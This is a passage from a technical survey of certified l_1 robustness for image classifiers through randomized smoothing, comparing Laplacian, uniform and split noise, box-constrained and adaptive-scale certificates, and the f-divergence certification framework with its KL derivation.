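Their optimality theorem extends this from flat noise to noise with a varying density. For any symmetric noise distribution that meets mild smoothness conditions, each region where the density exceeds a given level can be reshaped into a Wulff crystal of the same volume. Among all distributions whose regions have those volumes, the reshaped one has the slowest growth in error probability at p = ½, so it is the best choice for an input that the smoothed classifier only just gets right.

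The theorem does not cover larger values of p, where the table shows that the order of the three noises reverses. The theorem also compares only distributions whose regions have equal volumes. It shows that noise with density proportional to exp(−‖u‖_∞/λ), where ‖u‖_∞ is the largest absolute noise value, is better than Laplacian noise near p = ½, but it does not compare that noise with uniform noise.

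Against an l_1 attacker, the cubic counterpart of Laplacian noise has a certified radius of 2dλ(p − ½), where d is the number of input values. At equal variance, dλ is very close to √3·σ for an image-sized input, so the radius is almost exactly that of uniform noise. The radius grows linearly with p because changing one input value affects the density only at points where that value has the largest noise, which happens in one draw in d. The cubic noise has a tail, so its radius has no upper limit, but the tail matters only once the error probability is below 1/(2d). For ImageNet that is about 3 in a million, well below what 100,000 samples can establish.

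### Uniform against Laplacian noise on images

Yang and colleagues tested these predictions with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet 40-2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each type of noise, they trained networks on noisy images with σ from 0.15 to 1.5, then certified each network with the noise it had been trained on, using the usual 100,000 samples per image. At each radius, they report the best certified accuracy across all values of σ. The Laplacian figures come from their own replication of Teng and colleagues' method.

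| Certified accuracy (%) at l_1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplacian | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplacian | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 27 | 18 |

Uniform noise also clearly beat Gaussian noise on both datasets. After tuning, other noises with cubic regions, including the exponential one above and one with a power-law tail, matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10 but did not beat it. Noises with differently shaped regions did worse. The shape of the regions therefore seems to matter more than how heavy the tail is, which fits the theory.

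Stability training, the noisy-copy penalty of Li and colleagues, further raised the results for uniform noise, to 39% on ImageNet and 28% on CIFAR-10 at radius 4. Yang and colleagues list no Laplacian figures with the same training, so these gains can't be used to compare the two kinds of noise.

Each row of the table combines several networks with different noise levels, but a system in use must have one level, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The search over noise levels was also uneven. Yang and colleagues tested uniform noise up to σ = 3.5, because at σ = 1.5 it cannot certify any radius above 2.6, but they tested Laplacian noise only up to 1.5. To certify a radius of 4, a Laplacian network at σ = 1.5 needs p above 0.988, whereas a uniform one at σ = 3.5 needs only 0.83. Wider Laplacian noise might therefore have narrowed the gap at the largest radii, but it probably would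 not have closed it, since Laplacian noise at σ = 3.5 still needs p above 0.90. The extra noise levels matter much less at radii of 1 and below, where uniform noise already leads by 7 to 20 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues included both noises as baselines in their 2026 paper, with and without noise training.

| Certified accuracy (%) at l_1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
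| CIFAR-10, Laplacian, noise training | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, noise training | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplacian, ordinary training | 12.8 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, ordinary training | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet, Laplacian, noise training | 47.1 | 39.7 | 26.5 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet, uniform, noise training | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
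| ImageNet, Laplacian, ordinary training | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, uniform, ordinary training | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Lin and colleagues do not state whether they reran these methods or took the figures from elsewhere. The rows with noise training are within about four points of Yang and colleagues' results but not identical, which suggests a rerun. If so, they probably used the original networks, because the CIFAR-10 Laplacian row matches the Wide ResNet results to within a point, while they tested their own method on a ResNet-110 and a vision transformer.

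Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because an image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, yet it does rise in the table's CIFAR-10 row for uniform noise with ordinary training. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, Laplacian noise scores 34.2% with the looser PixelDP formula and 31.6% with the tight formula, which cannot happen if both use the same votes. Differences of two or three points between rows may therefore come from chance or differences in training, but the lead of uniform noise at radius 1 and above is much larger. Without noise training, neither choice of noise is useful. For comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at every radius.

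### Much of the gain comes from training

Uniform noise could certify more because its formula gives a larger radius for the same p, or because networks reach a higher p under uniform noise. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simpler networks and compared accuracy at equal σ.

A fully connected network had the same accuracy under all three kinds of noise. Uniform noise still certified more than Gaussian or Laplacian noise, but by a smaller margin, and here the advantage can only come from the formula. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, accuracy was much higher under uniform noise than under the other two, and with the Wide ResNet the difference was even larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement in certified accuracy comes from how well the classifier trains. When they compared networks with the same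 training accuracy under noise, uniform noise still gave much higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, except where training accuracy was close to 1. The formulas predict this exception, because Laplacian and Gaussian noise certify larger radii than uniform noise at high p.

The experiments on why convolutional networks do better with uniform noise used a fixed rotation, which mixes all the input values while preserving Euclidean lengths. Rotating only the images reduced the accuracy advantage, while rotating only the noise eliminated it.

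A likely explanation is that rotation turns each noise value into a weighted sum of thousands of independent ones. Such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the original noise was, so the three noises look nearly the same at each pixel after rotation. The first layer of a fully connected network also adds up thousands of noisy values, which would explain why the type of noise made no difference to it. A convolutional layer combines only a few neighbouring pixels at a time and can exploit the ±λ limit on uniform noise. Yang and colleagues say only that the architecture, the images and the noise work together, and that good noise has to suit the network as well as the attack.

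The size of the uniform advantage could therefore change with the architecture. The formula's share of it will not.

### Other ways to compare, and other noises

Comparing noise distributions at equal variance is convenient, but someone deploying a classifier cares about accuracy. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* that methods should be compared by how much they certify at the same accuracy on unperturbed images. They measure this with the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as zero. They also found that training and certifying with the same amount of noise is not always best. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 1 had 45.9% accuracy on unperturbed images and an average l_2 radius of 0.492 when certified at σ = 1, but 47.0% and 0.531 when certified at σ = 0.8. Yang and colleagues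 always trained and certified at the same noise level, so their figures may understate what each noise distribution can achieve.

Nandi and colleagues also trained a network on the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise, then certified each image once with each kind of noise. They took the larger radius when the two votes agreed, used the conclusive vote when there was only one, and abstained when the votes conflicted. Adding a uniform vote to a Gaussian one raised the average l_1 radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.742 to 0.783 and ordinary accuracy from 59.3% to 60.3%, and left the average l_2 radius unchanged.

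However, the combined guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate. Suppose the Gaussian vote has the larger radius, and an attacker moves the input beyond the uniform radius but within the Gaussian one. The uniform vote may then favour another class, in which case the system abstains. If the Gaussian vote is also inconclusive from the samples, the rule uses the uniform vote, and the system can return the wrong class.

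Zhang and colleagues tried instead to improve Laplacian noise itself. In high dimensions, the l_1 norm of this noise hardly varies. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and b = 1, it is about 3,072, give or take 55, so the noisy copies all lie in a thin shell far from the original. They wanted more copies near the original, where the base classifier is more accurate, so they multiplied the Laplacian density by ‖u‖₁^(−k), which moves the shell in to a distance of about (d − k)b. Choosing k = d/2 halves the distance and reduces the shell's thickness by a factor of only 1.4, whereas halving the scale b would halve both. The certified radius for the new noise has no closed form. They proved that the worst attack still puts the whole change into one input value, then estimated the bound by sampling the likelihood ratio for that attack.

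Using the networks that Teng and colleagues had trained, they certified one to four percentage points more images than plain Laplacian noise did. They certified 34% of images on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, compared with 30% for plain Laplacian noise, and 36% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, compared with 33%.

Yang and colleagues dispute the idea behind this. In their calculations at equal variance and equal p, concentrating the noise density at the centre only reduced the radius. Both findings can be right, because Zhang and colleagues compared certified accuracy, which also depends on p, and had an extra parameter to tune. The choice of network and noise made a larger difference. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' Wide ResNet reached 39% certified accuracy with plain Laplacian noise and 59% with uniform noise.

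## How has l_1 certification moved beyond independent noise on every coordinate?

The certificates described so far add independent noise of one fixed scale to every input value. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) used noise that is neither additive nor independent across input values, which allowed them to compute the vote exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Later papers account for the limited range of image values, or vary the noise scale between pixels or between images.

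### Splitting the range instead of adding noise

For each input value x_i between 0 and 1, Levine and Feizi's method draws a splitting point s_i uniformly from the range 0 to 2λ, where λ plays the same role as in uniform noise. A splitting point below 1 cuts the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the method replaces x_i with the centre of the piece that contains it. With a split at 0.6, values up to 0.6 become 0.3 and higher values become 0.8. A splitting point above 1 makes no cut, so every value becomes 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the method cuts the range repeatedly, at steps of 2λ.

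An attacker who moves x_i by δ_i changes the noisy value only if the splitting point falls between the old value and the new one. The point is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length 2λ, so the chance of this is |δ_i|/(2λ). The chance that at least one noisy value changes is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is r/(2λ) for a perturbation of l_1 norm r. If none changes, the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before. The probability of each class therefore moves by at most r/(2λ), and class A stays ahead as long as

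r < λ(p_A − p_B).

With p_B = 1 − p this is λ(2p − 1), the radius for uniform noise.

The chance that at least one of the events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. The splitting points can therefore depend on each other in any way, provided each one is uniform on its own.

Additive uniform noise does not have this property. Levine and Feizi's counterexample, with λ = 0.5, adds the same random number to two input values and uses a base classifier that returns A if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise cancels in the difference, so the classifier always returns A at (0.8, 0.2) and never at (0.6, 0.4). These points are only 0.4 apart in l_1, so under the uniform certificate the probability of A should fall by at most 0.4, but it falls from 1 to 0.

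### One random offset for the whole image

An ordinary image file stores each value at one of 256 levels, so the splitting points only need to lie halfway between neighbouring levels. That leaves 2λ × 255 possible positions for each point. If the points were independent, computing the exact vote would mean running the classifier on every combination of positions across thousands of values, which is infeasible.

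Levine and Feizi instead use one random offset for the whole image. They draw a pseudo-random shift for each input value before training and keep it fixed. The splitting point for a value is the offset plus that value's shift, wrapping round at 2λ. Across all possible offsets, each splitting point takes every position exactly once, so each is uniform on its own and the proof holds. Running the base classifier once per offset gives the exact probability of every class. With σ = λ/√3 as before, this takes 441 runs at σ = 0.5 and 3,091 at σ = 3.5, compared with the usual 100,000 samples.

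The fixed shifts keep part of the image visible. If every value had the same splitting point, about 92% of offsets at σ = 3.5 would turn the whole image uniform grey, and most votes would be the base classifier's answer to a blank image. With different shifts, roughly one value in twelve still carries information at each offset. The choice of shifts hardly matters. When Levine and Feizi retrained with three random seeds, the best certified accuracies differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

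Because the vote is exact, the certificate has no failure probability and the method never abstains for lack of samples. The method can also use the runner-up's true share, so it can certify an image on which A wins with less than half the vote. The guarantee is deterministic, but the base classifier remains a black box and doesn't need to be a specially built network. Inputs must take values from a fixed set of levels, a condition met by any attack delivered as an ordinary image file.

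### Split noise against uniform noise

Levine and Feizi reran Yang and colleagues' uniform-noise experiments on CIFAR-10, then trained the same Wide ResNet with split noise at the same 15 noise levels. The table gives the best result over all noise levels at each radius.

| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy (%) at l_1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.5 | 58.4 | 43.2 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
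| Uniform, stability training | 71.1 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| Split | 72.3 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| Split, stability training | 71.2 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 36.5 |

Split noise's lead over uniform noise grows with the radius. The split-noise network behind the 33.6% figure also classifies more unperturbed images correctly, 65.4% compared with 53.4% for the uniform-noise network behind the 17.1% figure. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5 on a single graphics card took 0.41 seconds with split noise and 13.44 seconds with uniform noise.

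To find out where the gain came from, Levine and Feizi tested a sampled version with independent splitting points. At σ = 0.15, all the methods performed about the same. At intermediate noise levels, the sampled version did no better than uniform noise, so the gain came from using the exact value of p instead of an estimate. At high noise levels, the sampled version did much better than uniform noise, and most of the gain came from a base classifier that is more accurate on noisy inputs.

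Split noise seems to produce a better classifier because of how it represents a value that the noise has wiped out. With uniform noise at σ = 3.5, about 92% of noisy values fall between −5.06 and 6.06, where they carry no information about the original value, and the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. Split noise turns all such values into exactly 0.5. The two representations carry the same information about each value, and a simple formula converts one to the other, so Levine and Feizi tried putting a trained denoiser in front of the classifier, but the gap remained at high noise levels.

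The ImageNet tests used 500 images at σ = 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, with results reported as curves. Split noise outperformed uniform noise in every setting, though exact counting helped less than on CIFAR-10. At high noise levels, stability training seemed to lower accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Images lie in a box

Valid images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so they lie in the box [0,1]^d, and an input outside it is easy to detect. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein) introduced l_1 attacks that search only the part of the l_1 ball inside this box, and found that earlier work had overestimated the l_1 robustness of its models. The standard certificates also cover perturbed images outside the box. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derived new formulas that exclude these images, and reported significant gains in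 certified l_1 robustness with the same classifiers and the same noise.

The box [0, 1]^d matters because the most damaging l_1 attack puts the whole change into one input value. A value x_i can rise by at most 1 − x_i and fall by at most x_i, so it can never move by more than 1. A change of total size 3 therefore has to be spread over at least three values, which weakens it. The box makes no difference to small radii if the image contains a pure black or pure white value, because an attacker can still put a change of up to 1 into that value alone.

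How much a noise distribution gains depends on how much spreading a change over more values weakens the attack. For Gaussian noise, only the l_2 length of the change matters. When each value can change by at most 1, an attacker with l_1 budget r gets the greatest l_2 length by changing as many values as possible by 1 and putting the remainder into one more. Changing four values by 1 gives an l_2 length of 2, so a Gaussian certificate with an l_2 radius of 2 covers every valid l_1 change up to 4, and a radius of 3 covers changes up to 9.

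For uniform noise the gain is smaller. Moving several values uncovers a fraction 1 − (1 − |δ_1|/(2λ))(1 − |δ_2|/(2λ))… of the old cube, which is only slightly less than the sum of the separate fractions. The radius can grow by at most 39%, and only when p is close to 1 and the noise is wide. The worst-case calculation for p = 0.9 and σ = 1, on an image with some pure black or white values, gives these l_1 radii:

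| Noise | Radius ignoring the box | Radius inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.80 |
| Laplacian | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.54 |

Uniform noise has the largest of the three radii without the box, but Gaussian noise has the largest with it. Yang and colleagues did not use the box in the experiments where uniform noise beat Gaussian noise. Recalculating the certificates with the box might change the ranking at radii above 1, but it would not change the ranking at radii below 1.

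Levine and Feizi's single-offset method probably gains little from the box. Its splitting points depend on each other, so an attacker who knows the fixed shifts can pick values whose splits fall in the damaging range at different offsets. The chances of a damaging split then add up across coordinates, as in the original bound.

### A different scale for each pixel

Some pixels matter more to a classification than others, so adding equal noise to all of them seems wasteful. In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) present a system called UCAN and prove a theorem that converts any certificate for equal noise into one for unequal noise.

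The idea is a change of units. Suppose value i gets Laplacian noise of scale b·m_i, where m_i is a multiplier for that value. Dividing every input value by its multiplier turns the noise back into ordinary Laplacian noise of scale b. The function that multiplies the values back and then runs f is just another base classifier, and the certificate holds for any base classifier. In the original units, the guarantee covers every δ with

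|δ_1|/m_1 + … + |δ_d|/m_d ≤ −b log(2(1 − p)).

With b = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers l_1 changes of up to 1.96 if they are confined to coordinates with a noise multiplier of 1, or up to 5.87 if they are confined to coordinates with a multiplier of 3. The theorem also covers noise that is correlated between coordinates, through a d × d matrix, but for ImageNet that matrix has over 22 billion entries, so Hong and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each coordinate. Adding a fixed offset to the noise does not weaken the guarantee, because shifting every input by the same vector before running f just gives another base classifier.

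The smallest multiplier, m, limits the largest l_1 ball inside this region, which has radius −b·m log(2(1 − p)). Extra noise on unimportant pixels therefore enlarges the certified region but does not directly increase the certified l_1 radius. The radius can improve only if p does, perhaps through a good offset or better training, and more noise usually lowers p. For worst-case l_1 changes, using the smallest scale on every value would normally work as well. Hong and colleagues stress that the l_p ball leaves out part of the region the theorem covers. They built three generators that choose the scales and offsets, two of them neural networks, and tested them on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii, a relative gain equivalent to going from 10% to about 28% in the best case.

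Unequal noise is more clearly useful when a model gives many outputs at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing* (2022) covers tasks such as segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and each label depends mostly on the nearby part of the image. Each output can have its own noise, stronger on the parts of the image that matter less to it. An attacker with a fixed budget must divide it between distant parts of the image, and so may be unable to change all the labels at once.

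### A scale chosen for each input

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* found that the noise scale giving the largest certified radius also varies widely across CIFAR-10 test images. Choosing the scale separately for each input could therefore increase certified radii, but it can break the guarantee. Suppose the system picks b = 1 for x and certifies a radius of 1.6. An attacker then submits an image at distance 0.5 from x, for which the system picks b = 0.25. The certificate bounds how the vote at b = 1 changes between the two images, but it doesn't cover the vote at b = 0.25.

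*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a second network to choose the noise level for each input. This helps if the attacker does not target the second network. If the attacker does, certified accuracy falls, and performance can deteriorate as the radius grows.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* shows that if the chosen noise scale is constant within distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate at that scale has radius R_c, then the prediction cannot change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Within R_σ, the system behaves exactly like one with a fixed scale, which the ordinary certificate covers up to R_c. The paper proves this for Gaussian noise and the l_2 norm, but the argument doesn't depend on either, so it should also hold for a Laplacian scale and l_1 distances.

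The difficult part is showing that the scale stays constant. Some earlier methods assigned a scale to a region around each test input and stored it, so the treatment of one input depended on which inputs had come before. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* treats the choice of scale as a classification problem and smooths the chooser as well:

1. A first network, smoothed with one fixed noise level, votes on which of a short list of scales to use. Its certified radius is R_σ.
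2. A second network, smoothed at the chosen scale, votes on the class. Its certified radius is R_c.
3. The system reports the smaller radius. Each vote may fail with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α, even if the two votes reuse the same random samples.

To train the chooser, the system certifies each training image at every candidate scale with only 100 samples, then labels the image with the scale that gave the largest radius. The fixed noise level in the first step must be at least as wide as the widest candidate, or R_σ would limit the result.

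Choosing the scale adds about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than that of earlier methods that vary the noise between inputs, by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% in relative terms at l_2 radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. An l_2 certificate also holds for l_1 perturbations up to the same radius, so these gains carry over to l_1.

### The highest reported l_1 results

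The highest l_1 figures reported up to 2026 appear to be those of Lin and colleagues. With uniform noise, their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, certifies 86.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0, and 71.6% and 49.9% of ImageNet images at the same radii. But it computes the vote from a linear approximation to the network instead of counting the network's own answers, so the certificate depends on the approximation's accuracy. This is a serious concern at large radii. A uniform-noise radius of 3 needs λ above 3, which shifts values between 0 and 1 by up to 3 in either direction, and a linear approximation made at x is unlikely to be accurate that far away. The 81.0% is also higher than the 73% of unperturbed images that Levine and Feizi's uniform-noise Wide ResNet classified correctly at about that noise level, though a better network could explain part of the difference.

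Among certificates that use the network's real answers, split noise has the best CIFAR-10 results here when the network is trained on noisy images without extra data. Its certified accuracy falls from 72% at radius 0.5 to 36% at radius 4.

On ImageNet, which method certifies the highest accuracy depends on the radius. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.5, and that result also holds at an l_1 radius of 0.5. Yang and colleagues' uniform noise with stability training certified 60% at that l_1 radius and 48% at radius 2. Judging by Levine and Feizi's curves, split noise probably certifies more than uniform noise at the larger radii.

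## How does the f-divergence framework prove robustness for any noise distribution?

The tight radii for Laplacian and uniform noise each came from a proof specific to that noise. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, give one argument that works for any noise distribution. The only fact it uses about the noise is an upper bound on the f-divergence between the distributions of noisy inputs before and after the input is perturbed.

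### f-divergences

Let P and Q be two distributions, and let w(z) be their likelihood ratio at the point z, the density of Q divided by the density of P. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio and average the result over points drawn from P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

Here f is the convex function, not the base classifier. The average of w under P is always 1, because the probabilities in Q add up to 1. The average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average, so D_f is never below f(1) = 0, and it is zero when P and Q are the same.

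Each choice of f gives a different divergence. The last column of the table uses the three-region example that illustrated the worst classifier. In that example, P has probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and Q has 40%, 30% and 30%, so the likelihood ratios Q/P are 0.57, 1.5 and 3.

| Divergence | f(u) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.30 |
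| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | u log u | 0.23 |
| Chi-squared | u² − 1 | 0.58 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 0.11 |

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q, here 30%. KL is the average under Q of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Chi-squared penalises large ratios more heavily than KL does. *Drago* (2024) defines chi-squared with u² − 1, while some papers use (u − 1)². Both give the same value because they differ by a multiple of u − 1, which averages to zero. Most f-divergences change when P and Q are swapped. In the example, KL becomes 0.20.

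The Rényi divergence, which Li and colleagues used for their l_1 radius, takes a logarithm after averaging, so it is not an f-divergence itself. But for any order α above 1, the function f(u) = u^α − 1 is convex with f(1) = 0, and the Rényi divergence of order α is

log(1 + D_f(Q‖P))/(α − 1).

A limit on either quantity therefore gives a limit on the other, and the framework can use both. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1. The Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, according to *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (2022). In the example it is 0.23 at order 1, 0.46 at order 2 and 1.10 at infinite order, where it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio.

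### The certification problem

Dvijotham and colleagues define the problem using a reference distribution, a set of perturbed distributions and a score. The reference distribution P is the distribution of noisy copies of x. The set contains the distribution of noisy copies of x + δ for every perturbation δ the attacker is allowed, which for l_1 robustness means every δ with an l_1 norm of at most r.

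The score depends on the class that the base classifier returns for a noisy input z. For the predicted class A and one rival class B,

- s(z) = +1 if the base classifier returns A,
- s(z) = −1 if it returns B,
- s(z) = 0 if it returns anything else.

The mean score is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which is p_A − p_B under P. The smoothed classifier still prefers A to B at x + δ if the mean score there is positive, and the two classes tie if it is zero. Certifying x at radius r means showing that the mean score is non-negative for every distribution in the set and every rival. Because the proof uses only the votes, the rival with the highest probability at x is the hardest to rule out, so checking the runner-up is enough.

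Zargarbashi and colleagues describe smoothing in the same general terms, as certifying the average of a bounded function when an attacker shifts the distribution.

We know neither the attacker's choice of δ nor which noisy inputs the base classifier assigns to A and B. The Neyman-Pearson argument handles the unknown classifier exactly, but it requires knowing how the likelihood ratio is distributed, which is simple for Gaussian noise but can be hard for others. Dvijotham and colleagues instead let the distribution itself vary over a larger set that is easier to search.

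### Enclosing the shifted distributions

The set of shifted distributions is not convex, so standard optimisation methods do not apply and the set is hard to search. For example, the average of two Laplacian distributions with different centres has two peaks, so it is not Laplacian.

The framework therefore starts by computing a number D that is at least as large as the divergence from P to any shifted distribution. With the divergence D_f, D is the maximum of D_f(Q‖P) over all permitted shifts, or an upper bound on that maximum. Every shifted distribution then lies in the set of all distributions Q with

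D_f(Q‖P) ≤ D.

This larger set is convex, because D_f is a convex function of Q. It also contains many distributions that no shift could produce. If the mean score is non-negative throughout the larger set, it is non-negative for every actual shift, so the certificate is valid. If the mean score is negative somewhere in the larger set, the method fails to certify x at that radius, even if the prediction is stable.

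Using several divergences together, each with its own limit, shrinks the set to the distributions that satisfy every limit. With the whole family of hockey-stick divergences, the enclosure does not weaken the certificate.

### Minimising the mean score

The next task is to find the distribution Q in the enclosing set with the lowest mean score. Since Q is just P with the density at each point multiplied by w, the problem can be written entirely with averages under P. The mean score under Q is E_P[w·s], the divergence is E_P[f(w)], and the probabilities in Q add up to E_P[w]. The task is therefore to choose w(z) ≥ 0 at every point z so as to

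minimise E_P[w·s], subject to E_P[f(w)] ≤ D and E_P[w] = 1.

This has one unknown for every possible noisy input. Lagrange multipliers reduce it to two unknowns in all. The multiplier μ ≥ 0 is a price on the divergence above D, and κ is a price on missing probability. Adding both charges to the mean score gives the Lagrangian:

L = E_P[w·s] + μ(E_P[f(w)] − D) + κ(1 − E_P[w]).

Collecting the terms that contain w turns this into

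L = κ − μD − E_P[w(κ − s) − μf(w)].

If w meets both constraints, the first charge is zero or negative and the second is zero, so L is at most the mean score. The smallest value of L over all w ≥ 0, whether or not they meet the constraints, is therefore a lower bound on the mean score of every Q in the set. This smallest value is easy to find because nothing in L links one point to another any more. At each point, the best ratio is the u that makes u(κ − s) − μf(u) as large as possible. Define

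f*_μ(v) = the maximum over u ≥ 0 of uv − μf(u),

which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of μf. Then for every Q in the set,

mean score under Q ≥ κ − μD − E_P[f*_μ(κ − s)].

The score takes only three values, so the average has only three terms, and the right-hand side becomes

κ − μD − p_A f*_μ(κ − 1) − p_B f*_μ(κ + 1) − (1 − p_A − p_B) f*_μ(κ).

This is the dual problem, and the certificate holds if some μ ≥ 0 and κ make the expression non-negative. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the derivation in this form in *CRFL*, with p_A and p_B written out. They use it to protect models that many parties train together, adding the noise to the model's weights instead of its input.

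Any pair of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, so a poor choice can shrink the certified radius but can't produce a false certificate. For each fixed u, the expression inside the maximum is linear in κ and μ, so the maximum is convex in them. The dual objective subtracts this maximum and is therefore concave, which means a solver can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

The best pair gives the true minimum over the enclosing set whenever D is above zero. This follows from Slater's condition, a standard condition in convex optimisation, which requires some candidate to have a divergence strictly below the limit. The unshifted distribution does, because w = 1 everywhere and its divergence is f(1) = 0. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026) makes the same point about a dual for choosing investments. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*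 (2018) uses the same two-number dual to find the largest average loss when the data distribution changes by a limited divergence.

### Why the model and the dimension drop out

The dual contains p_A, p_B, D and the function f. The base classifier affects the problem only through the share of P that it assigns to each score, so any two models with the same votes at x get the same certificate, whatever their architecture.

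The input dimension has no direct role either. The original problem had an unknown w(z) for every point z in the input space, which has 150,528 dimensions for an ImageNet image, but the dual has two unknowns whatever the dimension. The dimension can matter only through D, and for Laplacian noise with l_1 perturbations it does not affect D.

The proof also needs no samples from a shifted distribution, because all the averages are under P. The usual sampling procedure therefore supplies everything the dual needs from the model, which is a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B.

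There is a more direct way to see why the model does not matter. Running a classifier on both clouds cannot increase their Rényi divergence, and the same is true of every f-divergence. Xie and colleagues cite this as the data-processing inequality, and *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) relies on the same property, for a divergence based on Rényi's, to cover arbitrary neural networks. The score distinguishes only three outcomes: A, B or neither. Writing q_A, q_B and q_0 for their probabilities after the shift, and p_0 for 1 − p_A − p_B, the inequality becomes

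p_A f(q_A/p_A) + p_B f(q_B/p_B) + p_0 f(q_0/p_0) ≤ D.

Minimising q_A − q_B under this limit involves only three unknowns and gives the same minimum as the full problem. Replacing any w in the full problem by its average within each of the three score regions leaves the mean score unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. Some worst distribution therefore has a single likelihood ratio for each score.

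### The KL certificate in closed form

KL is the easiest divergence to solve by hand. With f(u) = u log u, the maximum of uv − μu log u is at u = exp(v/μ − 1), which gives

f*_μ(v) = μ exp(v/μ − 1).

Xie and colleagues solve the dual by changing variables to y = κ/μ and t = 1/μ. Dividing the dual objective by μ, which does not alter its sign, leaves

y − D − exp(y − 1)·(p_A exp(−t) + p_B exp(t) + 1 − p_A − p_B).

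The best t minimises the bracket, and setting the derivative to zero gives t = ½ log(p_A/p_B). The first two terms in the bracket then add up to 2√(p_A p_B), and the whole bracket becomes

M = 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)².

What remains is y − D − M exp(y − 1), which is largest at y = 1 − log M, where it equals −log M − D. The certificate therefore holds as long as

D ≤ −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

Dvijotham and colleagues reach KL by a different route, as a special case of their result for Rényi divergences.

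We can check the limit by solving the three-outcome problem for p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, where the limit is −log 0.6, or 0.511. The smallest change that produces a tie moves both probabilities to one half, and its KL divergence is ½ log(0.5/0.9) + ½ log(0.5/0.1), which is also 0.511.

### Laplacian noise and an l_1 shift

To apply this to Laplacian noise, we need the largest KL divergence that an l_1 shift of size r can cause. Suppose first that the attacker raises a single input value by r. Let v be the noise on that value around its new level, so that its distance from the old level is the absolute value of r + v. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is (|r + v| − |v|)/b, and KL is its average over the shifted noise:

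1. The average of |v| is b.
2. The average of r + v without the absolute value is r.
3. The value r + v is negative when v is below −r, which has probability ½ exp(−r/b). Because the Laplacian tail is exponential, v then lies below −r by an average of b.
4. Taking the absolute value turns each of these negative distances into a positive one, which adds twice the distance. This raises the average by 2 · ½ exp(−r/b) · b, so the average of |r + v| is r + b exp(−r/b).

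Subtracting b and dividing by b gives

KL = r/b + exp(−r/b) − 1.

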